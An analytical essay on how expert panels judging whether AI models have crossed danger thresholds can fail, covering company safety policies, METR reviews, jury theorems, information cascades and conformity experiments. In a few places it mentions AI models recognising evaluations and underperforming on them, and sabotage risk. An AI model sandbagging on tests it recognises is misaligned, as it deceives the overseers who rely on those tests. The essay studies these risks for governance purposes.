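# How expert panels fail when judging whether AI capability has crossed a danger line

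## What an expert panel on AI danger is asked to decide

An expert panel on AI danger judges whether an AI model has gained an ability that a safety policy, a law or a treaty treats as dangerous. The panel may be a committee of outside scientists, a regulator's board or, as at the AI companies Anthropic and Meta today, a few executives and the staff who brief them. It is needed when test scores can't settle the question. A model that fails every task in a well-made test of weapons knowledge doesn't need a panel, but if a model passes nearly all of them, the panel has to decide whether it has the dangerous ability or is only good at tests.

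In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could automate the work of a junior AI researcher. Its policy at the time barred it from training or deploying a model without adequate safeguards, and a model with this ability needed more of them. Anthropic (2026) determined that the model did not have the ability, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, the company also published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

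A company can end up there when its tests become saturated. Testers call a test saturated when models pass nearly all of it, and a higher score then gives them almost no new information. A model that could replace a junior researcher and one that could not may both score 97%. The problem has grown since February. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from the nonprofit evaluator METR, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

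### Thresholds and the words in them

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, set in advance, at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt development. Of the twelve company safety policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine contain such thresholds and eight give conditions for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish their thresholds but lets them define the thresholds themselves.

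Most thresholds are written in words that a panel has to interpret. As of December 2025, OpenAI's policy set its "High" level for biology and chemistry at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create a known threat. "Counterfactual" means help beyond what the novice could get anyway, and OpenAI fixed the comparison at the tools available in 2021. A panel applying this wording has to estimate what a novice could have done in 2021, estimate what the same novice can do with the model, and then decide whether the difference is "meaningful". Experiments can inform the two estimates, but the panel has to choose how large a difference counts as "meaningful".

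Small changes in wording can greatly change which models cross a threshold. Meta's first policy, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applied to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. In the second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one. A model that is one of several useful aids would not meet the first test but may well meet the second.

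Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective since July, has a threshold with a number in it for AI systems that speed up AI research itself. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress in AI capabilities doubles in rate. For the second test, the company must "observe or expect" a doubling compared with the fastest extended progress it has seen without much help from AI. Because progress multiplies, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, the gain is 9-fold, and a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain. This test also requires that it be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation, and a continuation of the trend must seem likely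 to bring still more acceleration. Anthropic has reworded the threshold twice since February, and admits in the changelog that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is about 2, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The threshold falls near the middle of that interval, which leaves room for disagreement. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared METR's public findings with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the METR and Anthropic researchers closest to the question leaned towards the view that the mid-July models had not crossed it.

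### A number or a judgment

One response to all this is to replace verbal criteria with a bright-line trigger, a rule that acts automatically when a measured score passes a set number. The best argument for it is that people choose the number before they know which model will reach it. A judgment is made later, when the finished model is waiting, competitors are shipping and a great deal of money depends on the answer. A number leaves little to lobby about by then. The result also arrives quickly, outsiders who have the test can repeat it, and everyone can see when a company goes ahead regardless. A number also addresses experts' concerns better than an opinion does. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, put 98 statements about thresholds to 166 experts in 2024. The respondents generally wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments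 can enforce, and they worried that companies would underestimate risks, on purpose or not, to stay below a line.

The argument against relying on a number is Goodhart's law. Once a score decides something valuable, people work to change the score itself, and it stops tracking what it stood for. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues saw this problem in the simplest number available, the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure and check but also easy to game and quick to go out of date. They widely agreed that it should not be the only basis for deciding whether a system is too risky. Scores on ability tests can saturate, as noted above, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses this second problem in audits of a recent model's behaviour.

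The line can also be in the wrong place from the start. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required a higher safety standard if a model could copy itself and keep itself running. A year later the company made this ability a checkpoint, which would prompt further testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards but would not automatically trigger the higher standard. It no longer believed that such abilities, at the level it had first set, required that standard. If Anthropic was right, a strict line would have imposed costly safeguards unnecessarily. A sceptic could say the company moved the line because it was inconvenient, and the policy's changelog alone cannot rule that out. In the same update Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance, arguing that such tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative".

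It turned instead to holistic judgment, which means weighing all the evidence without letting any single score decide. The case for this is strongest when a model's abilities are uneven. In September 2026 Anthropic had to say whether two new models could stand in for the rare specialists whose skill is the main barrier to novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document that accompanies the model's release, records the view that the model fell short, held "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same answer, because the newer model still had several of the weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in the older one. An expert who excels at nine steps of a ten-step project but can't do the tenth does not finish the project. An average over the ten steps hides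 this, but a person looking at the whole record can see it. That person can also consider things that no test covers, such as how staff actually use a model or what the next one is likely to do.

But the conclusion is then only as good as the people who draw it, and how well experts judge AI capability is an empirical question. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level, and there is no fixed set of tests that every model must take. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. These people know the models well, but they work for the companies that want to release them. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It suggests that third parties should eventually determine which safety arguments are adequate,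 which is close to what an expert panel would do.

The two approaches can work together. At Meta, certain levels of measured performance trigger further investigation, but people still have to decide its outcome.

### Two ways of being wrong

A missed crossing occurs when the panel says that a model has not reached the threshold but it has, and a false alarm is the reverse. With the same evidence, a panel can make one error rarer only by making the other more common.

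The panel has to judge both how likely it is that AI has crossed the danger line and how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose the probability of a crossing is p, a missed crossing does harm M, and a false alarm does harm F. Announcing "not reached" then has an expected harm of p × M, and announcing "reached" has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F. The second is smaller whenever p is greater than F / (F + M). If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the panel should announce a crossing at any probability above 10%, but if the two are equally bad, the threshold rises to 50%. Two members who agree exactly on the evidence can therefore vote differently because they weigh the errors differently, without either being mistaken about AI.

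Anthropic argues that F is larger than a delayed product and some lost revenue. If a careful developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This argument suits a company's interests, but it has some merit, and a panel that ignores it will set its bar too low.

Policies often determine what happens in cases of doubt implicitly, through the burden of proof. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force until February 2026, a model could be released with the existing safeguards if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, so doubt counted against release. In the current version, the research threshold is met "if we determine" that certain conditions hold. Under that wording, the threshold is not met while the company remains undecided.

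### Can it, should we stop, and who decides

Whether a model can do something is a factual question, however hard to answer, while whether to stop is a policy question that also depends on costs, competitors and how much risk a society will bear. The answers can diverge, as they did in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold, which METR treats as an early warning. Someone who had asked METR only whether the models were safe would have missed the second finding.

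A crossing need not lead to a halt either. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current policy has no such unconditional promise. Anthropic commits to delay as needed in narrower circumstances, for instance when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model. Judging that takes knowledge of rival companies, which an expert on biological weapons or machine learning may not have.

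A good reason to keep the questions of fact and policy apart is that panel members who know that "yes" will stop a product worth billions may start to demand more evidence before saying it. The separation is never complete, though, because deciding what words like "meaningful" and "substantially" mean is partly a policy choice, and so is deciding how likely it must be that the line has been crossed before an uncertain panel announces it.

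Panels also differ in whether their answer is binding or only advice that someone else may reject. Outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports only advise. Under the company's policy, they publish their criticisms, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company, have a binding say in one situation, when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are just as risky. Advice is easy to ignore, but binding power gives everyone with a stake in the answer a reason to care who sits on the panel.

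### Five ways a panel fails

Groupthink is the tendency of a cohesive group to suppress doubts and alternatives in order to stay united. Specialists who have worked together for years may agree within an hour, each mistaking the others' silence for confidence.

Political appointment means choosing panel members for the answers they are likely to give. A panel chosen this way can follow every rule of procedure and still reach the conclusion the appointing official wanted.

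Regulatory capture happens when a regulator or panel comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. It seldom requires bribery, because members drift toward the companies' view when they rely on those companies for data, future jobs and their sense of what is normal.

Consensus pressure pushes panels toward statements that every member can accept, so they leave out contested findings. If three of ten members believe that a model has crossed the threshold, the panel may publish a sentence about "growing uncertainty", and people outside the panel won't learn that three members held that view.

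A panel fails by delay when it doesn't answer before the decision that depends on its answer. The harm depends on the default rule, which sets what happens while the panel is undecided, divided or late. If release goes ahead by default, delay has the same effect as a verdict of "not reached".

### Why drugs, climate and reactors

No AI panel has a record long enough to show how often these failures happen, so the evidence must come from older institutions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote in public on questions about drugs, though it may disregard the result. These decades of yes-or-no votes by named people are about the closest available data on how panels judge thresholds. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science for the world's governments, whose delegates approve its summaries line by line and by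 consensus, so it is the natural place to look for consensus pressure. Nuclear regulators, who can order a reactor to shut down, guard against rare catastrophes in an industry that holds much of the technical knowledge, so their record is the most directly relevant to capture and delay.

An AI panel would have to work faster than the IPCC, the FDA or a nuclear regulator usually does. A full IPCC assessment takes more than five years. An FDA drug review commonly takes the better part of a year, including a day or two of committee meetings. A nuclear regulator can act at once in an emergency but may spend years on a new safety rule. According to the dates in Zinner, Anthropic issued system cards for new models on September 1, September 22 and November 9, 2026. It asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days. A panel working at the FDA's pace would often rule on a model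 that its maker had already replaced.

Feedback differs across these fields as much as speed does. When the FDA approves a harmful drug, reports of side effects usually build up over the following years. Climate projections can be checked against measured temperatures over decades. Reactors almost never melt down, but they regularly have minor faults and near misses that experts can learn from. An AI panel may get very little feedback. A missed crossing can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic acknowledged in a stock-market filing, quoted by Zinner, that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration of its own research until afterwards. A false alarm may never be detected, because if a model isn't released, no one sees whether it would have caused harm.

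An AI panel's greatest disadvantage is its limited access to evidence. A drug maker must give its trial data to the FDA, IPCC authors work mainly from published research, and nuclear inspectors have a legal right to enter plants and read the records. METR sees only what a company agrees to show it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on Anthropic's internal report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. The evaluators had much deeper access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so a second group of experts might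 have read it differently, but they cannot assess it from the published version.

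## What theory predicts when experts vote

A panel has to turn several opinions into one answer, usually by a vote. Mathematicians have studied this step since the eighteenth century, later joined by economists and political scientists. In most of their models, the question has a right answer that nobody knows yet, and each member has a piece of evidence that may be misleading.

### Why a majority should beat one expert

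In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published an optimistic result now known as the jury theorem. The theorem assumes that all members of a group are equally accurate, that each is right more often than wrong, and that their errors are independent, so one member's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. Under these assumptions, a majority is right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each member is right 70% of the time about whether a model has crossed a threshold, the majority on a panel of five is right about 84% of the time. This rises to about 90% for a panel of nine and about 98% for a panel of 25.

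Voting improves accuracy when individual errors cancel out, and errors with a common source don't cancel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), such sources include shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even a noisy or overheated meeting room. A secret ballot stops members from copying one another, but it doesn't remove these sources. If nine people have read the same misleading test report, they will tend to make the same mistake even when they vote privately.

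Suppose the evidence points the right way in five cases out of six, and each panel member is then right 80% of the time. In the sixth case it is misleading, perhaps because the AI model recognised the tests and underperformed, and each member is right only 20% of the time. Overall, each member is right 70% of the time. A majority of nine is right 82% of the time, compared with 90% if members with the same accuracy erred independently. No panel, however large, can do better than 83%, because adding members makes the wrong verdict more likely when the evidence is misleading.

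### How many opinions a panel really has

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, every pair of panel members has the same correlation r between their errors, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. If a single estimate has an error variance of v, the average of n independent estimates has a variance of v/n, and the average of n correlated estimates has a variance of v × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The correlated panel is therefore as precise as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent members.

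Nine members with a correlation (r) of 0.5 are equivalent to 9/5, or 1.8, independent members. Adding members hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which here is 2. The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide for yes-or-no votes.

A correlation of 0.5 is somewhat high but not absurd. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 40 panels whose members had estimated quantities in their own fields, where the estimates could later be checked against the true values. The mean correlation between experts was 0.39, which would make a panel of nine worth about 2.2 independent members. This doesn't measure AI panels directly, but I see no reason to expect a much lower figure for them, because the people who evaluate frontier models come from a small number of companies and institutes, use many of the same tests and may all be reading one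 company's report.

Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled why experts' judgments correlate. The most important factor was how closely the pieces of information that judges rely on, called cues, correlate with one another. Nine people from nine employers would therefore still make similar errors if they all worked from closely related test results. There is still some reason to add people, because in the model extra judges typically improved the result faster than extra cues did.

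Agreement within a panel is weak evidence that the panel is right. In Cooke's data, agreement did not predict performance. The experts who agreed most with their colleagues tended to be the more accurate ones on panels that were accurate overall, but the less accurate ones on inaccurate panels. An outsider who doesn't know whether a panel is accurate therefore learns little from its agreement.

### Speaking in turn

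So far we have assumed that members vote at the same time. If they vote one after another instead, they can fail to use most of the evidence they hold between them, even if everyone is rational. The economist Abhijit Banerjee showed how this happens in 1992, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) did too.

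Suppose a panel has nine members, each with private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and a crossing is initially as likely as not. The first speaker has evidence of safety and says "safe". If the second speaker also has evidence of safety, he agrees. If he has evidence of danger, it cancels hers and he tosses a coin. Suppose he says "safe". The third speaker has evidence of danger, which cancels the first speaker's evidence. The second speaker's answer is still weak evidence that the model is safe, because he probably had evidence for it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is safe is 57%, so the third speaker says "safe" too.

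The others learn nothing about the third speaker's evidence from her answer, because she would have given the same answer whatever her evidence was. The fourth speaker is in the same position, and so is everyone after that. This is an information cascade, a form of herding in which each person has good reason to follow the others. The panel can vote 9–0 for "safe" even when eight members had evidence of danger.

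When each member is right 70% of the time, about a quarter of cascades end in the wrong answer. A panel of nine that speaks in turn is therefore right about 75% of the time, compared with 90% if its members vote simultaneously. A 9–0 vote produced by a cascade rests on only the first two answers, so one convincing new test result can reverse it.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) contrasts groups whose members see only each other's choices with groups whose members also see each other's evidence. When members share evidence, it keeps accumulating and the group eventually settles on the right answer. An AI panel could imitate this by having members present their evidence before anyone announces a conclusion. This would work less well for a specialist's feel for a model, which is hard to put into words, or for company data that a member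 is not allowed to disclose.

The model doesn't fit a panel perfectly. People in the model choose for themselves and gain nothing by informing those who choose later, whereas panel members share one verdict. A member who cared only about that verdict would have a reason to reveal her contrary evidence to later speakers, so if she keeps quiet, she probably has another motive.

### Experts who want to look competent

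An expert may withhold evidence to protect her reputation. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) models experts who speak in turn and care only about seeming well informed. An audience hears what each expert says, later learns the truth and revises its opinion of the expert. If the shared belief already strongly favours "safe", an expert with evidence of danger concludes that her evidence is probably wrong. Reporting it would put her reputation at risk, so she gives the expected answer. In this model, an expert who is right 70% of the time withholds contrary evidence once the shared belief in "safe" exceeds 70%.

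Better experts can make the problem worse. If a member who is right 80% of the time speaks first and says "safe", colleagues who are right 70% of the time will keep any contrary evidence to themselves. The panel will then be right 80% of the time, no matter how many of these colleagues it has. Nine of them reporting independently would be right 90% of the time.

An old remedy is to let junior members speak first, as the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, did in capital cases. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that this order is best only in special circumstances, because several juniors who agree can silence a senior expert. With five or more experts of nearly equal standing, no speaking order brings out all the evidence. A committed opponent of the prevailing view can help, and may be the only member whose statements are still credible.

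Experts who all speak at once can't herd, but they still care about their reputations. Visser and Swank (2005), in *On Committees of Experts*, modelled a committee whose members exchange views simultaneously and then vote. The audience sees the decision but never learns whether it was right. Competent members see the facts alike in this model, so disagreement suggests incompetence, and even members who lost the argument gain by appearing to agree. Visser and Swank cite the committee that sets US interest rates, where only 8% of votes on policy directives between 1966 and 1996 were dissents. That fits their theory, but members who had persuaded one another would produce the same record. Publishing the debate may not help. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, predict that a committee forced to be transparent will hold pre-meetings in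 private.

The wish to look united can also change the verdict. If a committee is supposed to take a bold step only when all its members privately favour it, taking the step shows the audience that they agreed, while holding back suggests a split. Members then have a reason to take the step on weaker evidence than they should. An AI panel would be pulled towards false alarms if "reached" is the verdict that requires agreement, and towards missed crossings if "not reached" is. Visser and Swank's assumption that nobody checks the verdict fits AI panels fairly well, because a panel's errors may stay hidden for a long time.

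### When everyone must agree

A government worried about needless halts might require a panel to be unanimous before anyone can announce a crossing. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that requiring unanimity can make juries more likely to convict innocent defendants, and the same argument applies to expert panels. Under this rule, one member of a nine-person panel changes the result only if the other eight have voted "reached". A member whose own evidence points to "safe" can therefore reason that, in the only case where her vote matters, the others probably know something she doesn't. That gives her a reason to vote "reached" as well.

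If everyone always did this, the votes would carry no information, so in equilibrium members do it only some of the time. If nine members are each right 70% of the time, start from even odds and consider both errors equally bad, each does it about 77% of the time when their evidence points to "safe". The table shows the resulting errors, with missed crossings as a share of dangerous models and false alarms as a share of safe ones.

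| Rule for announcing "reached" | Missed crossings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 10% | 10% |
| Unanimity, each member follows her own evidence | 96% | almost 0% |
| Unanimity, members vote strategically | 48% | 20% |

With strategic voting, the unanimity rule produces twice as many false alarms as a majority vote and nearly five times as many missed crossings. If "not reached" is the verdict that needs unanimity, the two error rates swap. The panel would then miss 20% of crossings, twice as many as under a simple majority, even though giving every member a veto over "not reached" sounds cautious.

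The result depends on the strong assumptions that members want the same thing, know how accurate their colleagues are, and think through what the others' votes would imply. Most importantly, they must vote without first sharing their evidence. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) added communication and the possibility of a mistrial. As Visser and Swank describe that model, jurors can reveal their evidence honestly in a non-binding straw vote and then have no reason to vote strategically. When members have the same goals and pool their information, the voting rule makes no difference.

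Expert panels do talk before they vote, so the last row of the table is closer to a worst case than to a forecast. But Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that the unanimity rule seemed to promote discussion less well than some people had thought. One argument for unanimity is unrelated to information. According to *A Capture Theory of Committees*, giving many members a decisive vote makes a committee too expensive for an outsider to capture.

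### Why a 9–0 vote can be the wrong advice

The models so far mostly address how often a panel is right. Whether to stop also depends on the loss from each kind of error. By the rule from the previous section, stopping has the lower expected loss when p, the probability of a crossing, exceeds C/(C + L), where C is the loss from a false alarm and L the loss from a missed crossing (F and M in that section). If a missed crossing is three times as bad as a false alarm (L = 3C), the panel should stop at any probability above 25%.

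Now suppose that nine members each put the probability p that the model has crossed the line at 30%. If asked whether it has, all nine will answer "probably not", and the panel will report a 9–0 vote. With C at $1 billion and L at $3 billion, going ahead has an expected cost of $0.9 billion and stopping has one of $0.7 billion, so the panel should have recommended stopping. The members were asked which state was more likely, but the decision depended on whether p was above 25%. No member was captured, careless or afraid to speak, and adding a tenth with the same opinion would only have made the vote look more convincing.

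A panel can instead choose a voting rule that reflects the losses L and C. Suppose nine independent members start from even odds and each is right 70% of the time. Opposing votes cancel out, so only the margin matters. A 5–4 vote for "not reached" leaves a 30% probability of a crossing, while a 6–3 vote leaves 7%. If L = 3C, 30% is too high, so release should require six votes for "not reached". The calculation fails if those six members all relied on the same misleading report.

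Probabilities give a panel more information than votes, but nine estimates of 30% don't always combine to 30%. If all nine members have seen the same evidence, 30% is the natural combined estimate. If each started at 10% and rose to 30% on independent evidence, the combined probability is above 99.9%, because each of the nine findings raises it. If each started at 50% and fell to 30% on independent evidence, it is below 0.1%. To combine the estimates properly, the panel has to know each member's starting probability and which evidence they share.

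### What the models leave out

The jury theorem assumes that one answer is already correct before the group meets. The question of whether a novice can make a known pathogen with a model's help meets this condition, but the question of whether that help is "meaningful" may not if the policy doesn't define how much help counts. Two careful members can then disagree because they are answering different questions, and adding members won't bring the panel closer to the truth.

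Members may also agree about the evidence but disagree about whether wrongly approving something is worse than wrongly rejecting it, which the simplest models rule out. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, fitted a model that allows for this disagreement to transcripts and votes from FDA advisory committees between 2007 and 2020. They estimated that seven of fifteen committees had a better than 80% chance of making a correct recommendation, and that four had a chance below 50%. Those four did badly almost entirely because of how members weighed the two errors, rather than because of poor information. These estimates depend on the model, since nobody knows for certain which drugs deserved approval, but they suggest that better evidence alone won't fix a panel that weighs the errors badly.

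Canen and Iaryczower also found that cutting the time for deliberation would generally make recommendations much less accurate, which complicates the case for keeping members apart. Discussion makes members' opinions more alike, which lowers the effective number of independent opinions, but it also gives each member new evidence. The formula for the effective number accounts only for the loss of independence, so any gain in accuracy has to be measured separately.

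Most of these models also assume that nobody has bribed the members or picked them for their answers. *When Consensus Acquits* drops that assumption for courts and finds that a unanimous vote to convict can deserve less trust than one with a dissent, because a captured court would also be unanimous. In that case, the best rule is to acquit when every judge votes to convict, as the Sanhedrin did.

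The 70% accuracy in these examples is an assumption. If members are wrong more often than right, then under the jury theorem a larger panel is less likely to reach the right answer. For example, if each member is right 40% of the time, the majority of a five-member panel is right 32% of the time, and the majority of a nine-member panel 27%.

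## Experiments on how groups reach a judgment

Models of voting make assumptions about how people behave in a group. Since the 1950s, psychologists have observed that behaviour directly, usually by giving a small group a problem and controlling what each member hears or knows. They have found several ways that capable, honest people reach a bad answer as a group, and have tested some remedies.

### One ally against the majority

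In the most famous of these experiments, described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955), groups of seven to nine students said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Only one student in each group was a real subject. The others were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People normally make mistakes in fewer than 1% of these comparisons, but the 123 subjects who faced a unanimous majority made mistakes in 36.8%. About a quarter of the subjects never agreed with the majority's wrong answers, while some agreed nearly every time.

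Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but larger majorities, of up to fifteen, had no more effect than three. A lone doubter on a panel of four may therefore feel about as much pressure as one on a panel of nine.

A single ally who gave the right answers cut the subjects' errors to about a quarter of their usual level. Their error rate also fell, to 9%, when one of Asch's helpers broke with the majority by choosing a line that was even further off. When an ally joined the majority after six rounds, the subjects gave in about as often as if they had never had an ally. Their errors rose less if he left the room instead, saying he had an appointment.

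Asch also interviewed his subjects. Some had concluded that they must be wrong. Others suspected that the majority were following the first speaker, as in an information cascade, but went along anyway. All those who had yielded underestimated how often they did, which is a reason to doubt panel members who say they felt no pressure.

Later experiments have mostly found a smaller effect than Asch did. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 experiments with 4,627 people in 17 countries and found an average error rate of 29%, or 25% in the closest copies of Asch's design. Conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s, and it was higher in countries whose cultures put the group before the individual. In the American experiments, people conformed more when the wrong line was closer to the right length. This suggests that AI panels are more prone to conformity,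 because their evidence is much more ambiguous than the length of a line. Hiding a subject's answers from the majority made no significant difference, though only 14 of the 133 experiments did so. Secret ballots may therefore help less than hoped.

Recent replications still find the effect. *Conformity* (Adetula, Adetula and colleagues) describes a 2023 experiment by Franzen and Mader with 210 people in Switzerland. The error rate was 33%, but it fell to 25% when subjects earned one franc for each correct answer. Subjects also conformed 38% of the time when giving opinions on political statements. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 replication with 76 political science students in Bosnia and Herzegovina, 59% of whom conformed at least once. The students conformed more to a majority from their own group than to outsiders, and Bond and Smith saw the same pattern in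 the American experiments. An AI evaluator may likewise find it harder to contradict other evaluators than to contradict a panel of lawyers.

### Facts that nobody mentions

Everyone in Asch's experiment could see the same lines, but the members of an expert panel often know different things, and panels exist largely to combine that knowledge. In a hidden-profile experiment, the facts that all members know favour a wrong answer, and members can find the right one only by pooling the facts that each alone holds.

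Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked 228 students, in groups of four, to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. In 18 groups, every member read everything, and 15 of those groups (83%) chose A. In the other 38, each member read only two of A's good points, a different two for each person, so the group still had all eight. Only 7 of these groups (18%) chose A, although Stasser and Titus had told the students that other members might have information they lacked.

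Discussion could even make members' judgment worse. In one version of the experiment, 61% of members wrongly preferred candidate B before they talked and 75% did afterwards. The seven groups that correctly chose A all included at least two people who had favoured A from the start.

Stasser and Titus explain this partly by probability. A fact comes up if anyone who knows it mentions it, so a fact that everyone knows is more likely to come up. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 40% chance of mentioning it. In a group of three, a fact known to all has a 78% chance of coming up (1 − 0.6³), and a fact known to one person has a 40% chance. In a group of nine, the figures are 99% and 40%. People also tend to bring up facts that support the answer they already prefer, which widens the gap further.

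The same thing could happen to three evaluators deciding whether an AI model can do a junior researcher's job. All three have read the developer's report, and each has done some work of her own.

| Finding | Points to | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails most month-long projects | Not reached | All three |
| Most staff say it can't replace a junior colleague | Not reached | All three |
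| It finishes most of those projects without the test's time limit | Reached | First evaluator |
| Several teams now give it all their junior work | Reached | Second evaluator |
| It recognised some tests and underperformed on them | Reached | Third evaluator |

Each evaluator sees two findings for "not reached" and one for "reached", so if all five findings carry equal weight, a first vote would be 3–0 for "not reached". But together the evaluators have three findings for "reached" and two against. If each independently has a 40% chance of mentioning the finding that only she has seen, all three of these findings come up 6% of the time. A chair who sees the 3–0 vote may also decide that there is nothing to discuss, and the panel then misses the crossing.

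Lu, Yuan and McLeod later combined 65 hidden-profile studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, they were between four and five times less likely. Larger groups don't solve the problem, because they tend to talk for longer but spend more of the discussion on facts that everyone already knows. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked three-person groups to work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts than unshared ones, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

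Repetition can also mislead people who are judging alone. Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, played 84 people recorded descriptions of four applicants for a room in a shared flat. Without repetition, listeners in a separate test had rated applicant D at 60 out of 100 and applicant B at 46. When the recording repeated more of B's good points and D's bad ones, the ratings were 55 for D and 56 for B. Listeners who were told to ignore the repetitions still rated B five points higher than D. In a second experiment D stayed ahead, but by less than without repetition. A panel judging AI capability faces the same problem if a developer's report makes a reassuring point in the summary, the main text and the conclusion, but a worrying one only once, in an appendix.

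### Why discussion makes groups more extreme

Group polarization is the tendency of discussion to move a group further in the direction its members already leaned. Panel members who start out thinking it somewhat unlikely that an AI's capability has crossed a danger line may think it very unlikely by the end of their meeting.

One explanation, which Stasser and Titus take from the psychologists Burnstein and Vinokur, is that members hear new arguments for the side they already favour. Suppose there are seven equally good arguments for A and four for B. Each of three members knows all four arguments for B but only five of those for A, including one that the others don't know. Each member starts with a slight preference for A, five arguments to four. If they share everything, they end with a stronger preference, seven to four, which is justified because independent reasons add up.

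Polarization is a mistake when members become more confident without learning anything. In Stasser and Titus's fully informed groups, support for candidate A rose from 67% before discussion to 85% afterwards, although every member had already read all the information. This shift happened to favour the better candidate, but the hidden-profile groups shifted towards B, the worse candidate, by a similar amount. A panel's growing confidence during a meeting therefore gives outsiders little reason to trust it, unless its members can name something they learned there.

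### How much of groupthink survives

The psychologist Irving Janis developed the theory of groupthink in the early 1970s from failures of American policy. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) lists his first four cases as the neglect of Pearl Harbor's defences in 1941, the advance into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. Janis contrasted them with two decisions he thought groups had made well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He later added the Watergate cover-up, which he considered the best example of groupthink.

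According to the theory, a cohesive group is most at risk when it is cut off from outside experts, has a leader who promotes a preferred answer, lacks a methodical procedure and is under stress. Its members then overrate the group, keep their doubts to themselves and pressure dissenters. Some become "mindguards", who shield the others from unwelcome information. The group considers few alternatives and plans poorly for failure.

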